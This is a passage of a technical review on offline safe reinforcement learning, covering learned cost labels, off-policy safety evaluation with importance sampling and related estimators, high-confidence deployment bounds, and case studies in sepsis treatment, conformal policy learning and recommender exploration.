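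Wang and Zhang trained MoViL's viability networks on between 25% and 100% of the data for three tasks, and neither reward nor cost changed much. This only seems to contradict the earlier finding, because they reduced the amount of data without removing the accidents. If a dataset of a million transitions has 20,000 violations, a random quarter of it still contains about 5,000, whereas Xue and colleagues' procedure would leave 980,000 transitions and no violations.

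MoViL's test was also easier than PROCO's because Wang and Zhang kept the imitation policy and the cost critic fixed, and both had learned from the full dataset. That policy came close to meeting the limit even without a safety check, so weaker viability networks could reduce safety only so much. In PROCO's test, the missing violations affected everything the methods learned about danger.

The two studies suggest that the kind of data matters more than the amount, at least once a dataset is fairly large. They don't prove it, because they used different methods and tasks, and neither varied the amount of data separately from the share of violations. Training MoViL on PROCO's accident-free datasets would be a fairer test. Its labels would then all be "yes", so there is little reason to expect it to do better than imitation.

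### Accidents without cost labels

Some datasets contain plenty of unsafe behaviour, but nobody has recorded the cost of each step. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, start from a large set of unlabelled runs with high reward and up to 50 runs that a person has marked as bad, such as drives through red lights. OSIL learns a cost between 0 and 1 for every state and action by comparing bad runs with unlabelled ones. If C_bad and C_other are the total estimated costs of two runs, the model's probability that the first is worse is

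exp(C_bad) / (exp(C_bad) + exp(C_other))

and training pushes this probability towards 1. Totals of 3 and 1 give 88%. An unlabelled run may also be unsafe, but on average these runs cost less than the marked ones, so the comparison is usually right. OSIL then trains a cost critic on the learned costs, and a policy that imitates the unlabelled runs while avoiding actions with a high estimated cost.

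Burnwal and colleagues report that OSIL outperformed the best comparable method by a factor of nearly 2.8 across six DSRL tasks. In the task they studied most closely, results gradually worsened as they cut the number of bad runs from 50 to 20, 10 and 5. OSIL still did better than the other methods when a fifth of the runs marked as bad were mislabelled.

An experiment by Burnwal and colleagues also suggests that the kind of example matters. They added low-reward runs to the small set of bad examples, so that it contained fewer costly ones, and none of the methods they tested learned a safe policy. They warn that an agent may fail to avoid a type of bad behaviour if the examples don't include it.

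*SafeMIL* (2025) addresses the same problem with *multiple-instance learning*, in which a label applies to a whole run and the algorithm has to work out which steps were responsible for it. Its median performance was 3.7 times better than the best earlier method's. Both approaches reduce the work of labelling, but they still need data that contains accidents. In OSIL's six test tasks, the average cost of the unlabelled runs ranged from 39 to 130, so they contained many violations.

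*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) includes demonstrations in its required data in which the agent intentionally breaks the constraints, so that the algorithm can learn where the safe region ends. Collecting such demonstrations is practical in a simulator, or for a slow robot among soft obstacles, but not where a single violation could injure someone.

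## Checking a policy's safety from recorded data

The most direct way to check whether a trained policy is safe to run is to try it, but the trial could cause harm if the policy is unsafe. *Off-policy evaluation* instead uses episodes recorded under the behaviour policy to estimate how the target policy would perform.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* gives each recorded episode a weight, which is larger if the target policy would have produced that episode more often. Let τ be an episode with states s₁, s₂, … and actions a₁, a₂, …. Its probability under the target policy π is

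P_π(τ) = p(s₁) × π(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁, a₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × …

The behaviour policy β has the same formula with β in place of π. Dividing one by the other cancels the start state and all the transition probabilities, which nobody knows, and leaves only the action probabilities:

ρ(τ) = P_π(τ) / P_β(τ) = Π_t π(a_t|s_t) / β(a_t|s_t)

If C(τ) is the total cost of an episode, then

Σ_τ P_β(τ) ρ(τ) C(τ) = Σ_τ P_π(τ) C(τ)

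so the average of ρ(τ)C(τ) over the recorded episodes is, in expectation, the target policy's true cost. This needs no critic and no model of the environment. It does need the behaviour policy's action probabilities, and β must have some chance of taking every action that π might take, a condition called *common support*.

Even with common support, the weights can become extreme. Suppose the behaviour policy picks each of two actions half the time, the target policy picks the first with probability 0.9, and episodes last 20 steps. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.8 or 0.2. An episode with only the first action has a weight of 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000. The target policy would produce this episode 12% of the time, but the behaviour policy produces it about once in a million episodes. A dataset of a million episodes has a 39% chance of not containing it.

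The *effective sample size* measures how much information remains after weighting:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The average weight here is 1, and the average squared weight is 1.64²⁰, or about 19,800. A million episodes therefore have an effective sample size of about 50, meaning they give about as much information as 50 episodes from the target policy. Fifty episodes without an accident would only show, with 95% confidence, that the accident rate is below about 6%. The effective sample size would be about 7,100 with 10-step episodes, and usually no more than about a dozen with 40-step episodes.

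*Per-decision* importance sampling improves estimates of early costs because it weights the cost at each step using only the actions up to that step. In the example, the effective sample size is about 610,000 for the first step but still 50 for the last.

Another remedy is to cap the weights. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) caps them at the square root of the number of episodes, which would be 1,000 here. The cap reduces the noise but also lowers the average weight in the example from 1 to about 0.52. If every episode had the same cost, the estimate would be about half the true value. This underestimation is cautious for a non-negative reward but dangerous for a cost.

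### When the target policy's action was never recorded

The estimate can be wrong without appearing noisy if common support fails. The robot in the earlier example can brake at no cost or accelerate at a cost of 100. The behaviour policy always braked, and the target policy accelerates a tenth of the time. Every recorded episode has a weight of 0.9 and a cost of 0, so the estimated cost is 0, but the true cost is 10. The weighted costs are all identical, so their sample variance is zero and a standard confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.

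Scoring safety instead of harm reverses the direction of this error. An episode scores 1 if it has no accident and 0 otherwise. Every recorded episode contributes 0.9 × 1, so the estimated probability of staying safe is 90%, and the missing 10% counts as possible harm. For costs with a known maximum, the designer can likewise score each episode by the maximum minus its cost.

This protection disappears under *weighted* importance sampling, a popular variant that divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. It reduces the noise considerably, but here it gives an estimate of 0.9/0.9, or 100% safe. The average weight is therefore worth checking separately. It should be close to 1, and a value well below 1 means the data may be missing part of what the target policy does.

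No estimator can fill this gap from the data alone. The recordings would look the same whether accelerating cost 0 or 100, so any estimate of the policy's cost must be wrong by at least 5 in one of those cases. *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (2014) proves a more general lower bound on the error of any estimator for single-step decisions.

### Fitted Q evaluation, doubly robust estimates and density ratios

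*Fitted Q evaluation* avoids multiplying weights by training a cost critic for the finished policy. It repeatedly applies the Bellman update, with next actions drawn from the target policy, and then averages the critic's estimates at the start states. Because the policy no longer changes, training can't shift it toward actions whose cost the critic underestimates. But picking the policy with the lowest estimate from a list again favors policies whose cost is underestimated. Actions missing from the data also remain a problem. In the braking example, a critic that starts at zero would again give a cost of 0.

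Even with better theory, reliable evaluation depends on how well the data cover the states and actions a policy could reach. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) proves that complete episodes allow efficient evaluation when every policy's value is linear in known features, but its error bound still includes a factor for poor coverage.

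A *doubly robust* estimate starts from the critic's prediction and corrects it with weighted records. For a single decision, it is the average of

Σ_a π(a|s) Q_c(s, a) + [π(a_rec|s) / β(a_rec|s)] × [c − Q_c(s, a_rec)]

where a_rec is the recorded action. Suppose the behaviour policy accelerated 10% of the time, the target policy accelerates half the time, and the critic puts the cost of accelerating at 60 instead of 100. The critic's prediction for the target policy is 30. Each record of accelerating then adds 5 × 40 = 200, and these records make up a tenth of the data, so the correction is 20 and the total is 50, which is right. The standard deviation per record is 60, compared with 150 for plain importance sampling, because the weights now multiply only the critic's errors.

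The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is right on average if either the action probabilities or the critic is right. If the recorded data contain no examples of accelerating, though, the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 30. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) extends the method to many steps by applying the correction backwards from the end of each episode, which brings back the product of weights. Thomas and Brunskill developed the method further in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, often reducing the mean squared error by orders of magnitude compared with earlier estimators.

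*Density-ratio* estimators weight single steps instead of whole episodes. The weight of a recorded state and action is d^π(s, a)/μ(s, a), the same ratio whose maximum defines the concentrability coefficient. If earlier actions in the 20-step example had no effect on later states, this weight would be 1.8 or 0.2 at every step, however long the episode. A million episodes would give an effective sample size of about 12 million independent steps instead of 50 episodes. In practice, the estimator has to learn the ratios, usually by finding weights for which the visits entering each state balance the visits leaving it. Errors in the learned ratios cause errors in the cost estimate, and the ratio is infinite for a missing action.

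*Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) instead considers all value functions that fit the recorded transitions well enough and reports the lowest and highest value they give the policy. In the braking example, the data are consistent with any cost from 0 to 100 for accelerating, so the method would report a range of 0 to 10 for the policy's cost, which reflects the missing data. With continuous actions, the method limits how sharply the value functions may vary, because otherwise the interval would be too wide to use. A designer who assumes too much smoothness could get a narrow interval that excludes the true value.

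### Keeping the old policy unless the bound is good enough

A deployment decision needs a bound as well as an estimate. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, proposed a method for computing a lower bound on a policy's expected return from other policies' episodes. A version for single decisions appears in a paper on recommender systems by Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*. With n records and a permitted error probability δ, the bound is

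(average of z) − √( 2 log(2/δ) Var(z) / (n − 1) ) − 7 z_max log(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Here z is the score times its weight, with the weight capped at τ, and z_max is the largest value z can take. The second term accounts for variation in the sample, and the third accounts for rare, large values the sample may have missed. The method picks τ using a twentieth of the data and computes the bound from the rest. Because the score is never negative, capping can only lower the estimate, so the bound remains valid.

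For the 20-step example, let the score be 1 for every episode without an accident, and suppose that none of the million episodes had one. Without a cap, the third term alone is about 1.1, more than the whole scale, so the bound is useless. The best cap is about 14,000, and with typical weights it gives

0.89 − 0.18 − 0.12 = 0.59

So a million accident-free episodes from another policy would show only that the target policy stays safe at least 59% of the time. If the target policy had produced those episodes itself, they would show that its accident rate is at most about three in a million.

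Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh turned the bound into a deployment rule in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. The user chooses a minimum performance and a δ, and the probability that the algorithm returns a policy below that minimum is at most δ. A common form of the rule uses one part of the data to choose a candidate and another to test it. If the candidate's bound is too low, the old policy stays. Keeping the old policy makes sense only if it is acceptable, since a failed test of the candidate doesn't show that the old policy is safe. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) also computes an upper bound, so a designer could require the new policy's lower bound to exceed the old policy's upper bound.

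Repeating the test weakens the guarantee. The original paper put the probability of an error over k rounds at 2δ at most, but Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. At δ = 0.05, the bound after ten rounds is therefore 50%, not 10%, and after twenty rounds it reaches 100% and guarantees nothing.

Strict bounds are often too wide for any new policy to pass. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* notes that practitioners usually replace them with a normal approximation. Another option, the statistical *bootstrap*, draws many new datasets from the recorded episodes, with replacement, and measures how much the estimate varies. It is unrelated to bootstrapping in the Bellman update. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) recommends such approximate intervals for robotics, where strict bounds can need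 impractical amounts of data. But if the original dataset contains no accident, neither does any resampled one, so the interval for the accident rate again runs from 0 to 0.

### SNPL

Companies often have thousands of candidate policies, and testing them all on the same data produces false passes. If 2,949 policies were all just short of acceptable and each had a 10% chance of passing by luck, about 295 would pass. The usual remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, makes each test stricter in proportion to the number of tests. Choosing a policy with one part of the data and testing it on the rest avoids the stricter test, but leaves fewer records for each step.

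*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) uses the whole dataset both to shortlist policies and to test them. It computes a lower bound for each policy, adds random noise, and shortlists the policy if the noisy bound exceeds a noisy threshold. The noise ensures that changing a single record hardly affects the probability of any particular shortlist. This idea comes from differential privacy, a technique for hiding individual records in published statistics. Because the shortlist depends so little on chance details of the data, the final bounds need only a small extra correction for the selection, plus one for the number of shortlisted policies. A shortlist of ten policies instead of 2,949 shrinks the main part of the margin by almost 30%. If no shortlisted policy passes, SNPL returns the old policy.

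Cho and colleagues tested this on data from a randomised trial at a large technology company. Each policy decided which users should get text messages, and had to improve user retention without raising the cost of messages by more than 50%. The permitted error probability was 10%. The researchers reserved about 13,000 records for choosing among the 2,949 policies and repeatedly drew samples from those records. With samples of 12,000 and strict bounds, SNPL found an acceptable new policy in 99% of simulations, compared with at most 34% for data splitting or the Bonferroni correction. SNPL never returned a policy that broke the limits. With samples of 500 records or fewer, up to 44% of the new policies returned by data splitting with approximate bounds broke them.

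SNPL is useful mainly when effects are small compared with the noise in the data. When differences are clearer, the noise it adds to protect the selection can hurt more than it helps. In one such artificial problem with 500 candidate policies, SNPL found an acceptable policy only 19% of the time, compared with 63% for the Bonferroni correction.

The guarantee assumes that the records are independent, that the treatment probabilities are known, and that every kind of user has at least some minimum probability of receiving each treatment. A randomised trial can meet all three conditions by design, and this one gave each treatment half the time. Each user received only one decision, so each weight was a single ratio of at most 2 rather than a product of 20 ratios. The results therefore provide little evidence about a robot or a patient whose next state depends on earlier actions.

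### Sepsis treatment

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors adjust its treatment repeatedly as the patient's condition changes. Mandyam and colleagues used a popular sepsis simulator to test whether artificial patients can make up for limited records. In a simulator, researchers can run the target policy and compare its true value with the estimates, which a hospital can't do.

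Their method, DR-PPI, splits the recorded episodes in half. It trains a generative model on one half to simulate how patients respond, then runs the target policy on simulated patients. From the other half it computes a correction, the average difference between real outcomes, weighted by importance sampling, and the model's outcomes for patients with the same starting condition. It then swaps the halves and averages the two results. Mandyam and colleagues also tested it on inventory control, the simulated HalfCheetah robot, and hospital records of patients who received potassium. The table gives the widths of the 95% confidence intervals, and "missed" marks intervals that did not contain the true value.

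| Setting | True value | Model alone | Width, importance sampling | Width, artificial data simply added | Width, DR-PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | −428.5 | −100.5 | 1,930 | 55 (missed) | 1,918 |
| Sepsis simulator | −0.56 | −0.40 | 1.58 | 0.008 (missed) | 1.19 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,976 | 1,424 | 282 | 152 (missed) | 282 |
| Potassium records | 0.746 | 0.69 | 1.19 | 0.008 (missed) | 1.19 |

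Adding artificial patients to the real ones gave the narrowest intervals, but none contained the true value. A large number of artificial patients reduces random variation but doesn't remove the model's systematic errors. DR-PPI's intervals did contain the true value, but its interval for sepsis was 1.19 wide. The sepsis simulator usually scores a discharge as 1 and a death as −1, so that interval spans about 60% of the scale and would hardly help a doctor choose between two reasonable treatments.

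Evaluation with a critic was no more reliable. When Mandyam and colleagues estimated the policy's value for a given starting condition by bootstrapping a fitted critic, the interval for sepsis was only 0.02 wide and missed the true value. The intervals for the inventory and HalfCheetah tests also missed the true values. Ordinary doubly robust intervals became extremely wide for HalfCheetah and the potassium records because the critic had not learned accurate values.

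In 50 trials per setting (25 for HalfCheetah), DR-PPI's intervals contained the true value 96 to 98% of the time. A measured rate of 96% in 50 trials is compatible with a true rate as low as 86%. Mandyam and colleagues suggest computing both the DR-PPI interval and a bootstrapped importance-sampling interval and using the narrower one. This can weaken the guarantee, because if each interval misses the true value 5% of the time, the narrower one could miss it up to 10% of the time.

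Mandyam and colleagues' other method, CP-Gen, produces intervals for individual starting conditions using *conformal prediction*, which sets the width of an interval from the errors on held-out examples. It assumes, among other things, that similar patients receive similar treatment and respond similarly. Its intervals contained the true value in 92% of the sepsis trials, slightly below the 95% target. They attribute the shortfall partly to the simulator's abrupt changes between states and partly to the large difference between the two policies.

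DR-PPI's guarantee holds only as the number of episodes grows, and it assumes common support, bounded weights and known action probabilities. Hospitals don't know how likely a doctor was to choose each dose, so they have to estimate it. In the inventory task, where the behaviour policy chose each of 11 actions with probability 0.091, coverage began to fall once the estimates were off by 0.01. Errors of this size can compound quickly over an episode. If every probability in a 20-step episode is too high by 0.01, the episode's weight is about one eighth of what it should be.

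The potassium test may also violate common support. Mandyam and colleagues used patients with doses below 20 milliequivalents per litre as the behaviour data and patients with higher doses as the target. If the doses in the two groups do not overlap, the behaviour data contain no direct evidence about the target group's treatment. A fitted model of the doctors' choices could still assign a high dose a small positive probability, which would give a finite weight even though no patient in the behaviour data received that dose.

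Hospital records have a further problem that simulated patients do not. Doctors treat sicker patients differently, partly based on signs of illness that the records leave out. Suppose half of all patients are severely ill in a way the data don't show. A drug lowers the risk of death from 40% to 30% for these patients and from 10% to 5% for the others. Doctors give it to 80% of the severely ill patients and 20% of the others. The records then show 25% mortality with the drug and 16% without it. A policy that never gives the drug would appear to have 16% mortality, but its true mortality is 25%, compared with 17.5% if every patient received the drug. Coverage looks perfect because half the patients received the drug and half did not, and adding more patients would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the bias.

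### Conformal policy learning

Average results can also hide harm to individuals. In *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Jin and Egami (2026) limit the probability that a policy treats someone who would have done better without treatment. They consider a single decision with two options and a good or bad outcome. Nobody can observe this harm directly, because each person's outcome is seen only with treatment or only without it.

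Their method therefore looks for records that *might* involve harm: treated people with a bad outcome, who might have done well untreated, and untreated people with a good outcome, who might have done badly with treatment. For each kind of person it uses whichever group gives the tighter limit on harm. It ranks everyone with a score that is lower when the expected benefit is large compared with the possible harm. For a new person it computes

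p = (1 + number of possible-harm records with the same or a lower score) / (1 + number of records used)

and recommends treatment if p is at most α, the permitted harm rate. With 999 records and α = 0.025, a person with 19 such records at or below their score has p = 0.02 and gets the treatment. With 30 such records, p would be 0.031, and the person would not.

The guarantee holds for any sample size, even if the scores come from a poor model, because a bad ranking only makes the policy less useful. The proof requires a randomised experiment with known treatment probabilities, and new people from the same population. For observational records, the guarantee holds only in large samples, requires a correct model of either the treatment choices or the outcomes, and assumes that the recorded features account for who got treated. The hidden severity in the sepsis example violates this last assumption.

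Jin and Egami applied the method to a trial in which ChatGPT tried to talk participants out of a conspiracy theory they believed. A good outcome was a belief score below 50 afterwards. The version that aimed for the most good outcomes would have treated 605 of the 667 people in the test group.

| Policy | People treated | Estimated limit on harm | Good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |
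| Conformal, most good outcomes | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
| Conformal, most people treated | 615 | 2.1% | 25.0% |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |

The permitted harm rate was 2.5%. The estimates have standard errors of about 0.9 percentage points, so this test alone can't confirm that the policies met the limit. The assurance comes from the theorem, which limits harm as a share of everyone, including people the policy leaves untreated. A policy that treated 2.5% of people at random and harmed them all would still meet the limit. The limit also applies to an average over possible datasets, so the policy learned from a particular dataset may exceed it.

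### Safe exploration of new actions

Recommender systems regularly have no data on some actions, because new films and songs have no recorded users. Kiyohara and colleagues define safety as earning at least 95% of the old policy's average reward. Their method, Safe OPG, trains a policy with a penalty that keeps it close to successful recorded choices, and raises the penalty whenever the lower bound on the policy's average reward falls below the safety threshold. New items add nothing to this bound because they have no records. Because rewards are never negative, leaving these items out makes the bound too low and the policy conservative.

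The method was tested on a dataset of documents and labels, turned into a recommendation task with 8,000 recorded actions and 2,000 new ones. The table shows how many of 30 runs fell below the safety threshold and how often the new policy chose new actions, first when the old policy was poor and then when it was nearly optimal. A second method, DEPSUE, deploys five policies in succession and learns from each one's results.

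| Method | Unsafe runs, poor old policy | New actions, poor old policy | Unsafe runs, good old policy | New actions, good old policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary off-policy learning | 30 | 17% | 30 | 13% |
| The same with CQL | 30 | 28% | 30 | 30% |
| Old policy, with 5% random new actions | 0 | 5% | 0 | 5% |
| Safe OPG | 0 | 9% | 0 | 1% |
| DEPSUE, five deployments | 0 | 11% | 2 | 2% |

Both methods that relied on a learned reward model, including the one with CQL's conservative values, failed in every run. Safe OPG was always safe here but hardly tried anything new when the old policy was good. The simple mixture follows the old policy 95% of the time, so with non-negative rewards it earns at least 95% of the old policy's average reward without needing any estimate.

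Kiyohara and colleagues describe DEPSUE as meeting the safety constraint perfectly, but their results include the two unsafe runs in the table. Safe OPG's bound is also weaker than it looks, because the formula requires the policy to be independent of the data used to test it, and the algorithm repeatedly adjusts the penalty using those data. A final test on a third, unused part of the data would restore the guarantee.

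DEPSUE can explore more because it applies the threshold to the average over all deployments so far. If the threshold is 95 and the first policy earned 105, the second may earn as little as 85. A music service can reasonably let a good month make up for a worse one, but a hospital can't offset avoidable deaths this month with unusually good results last month.
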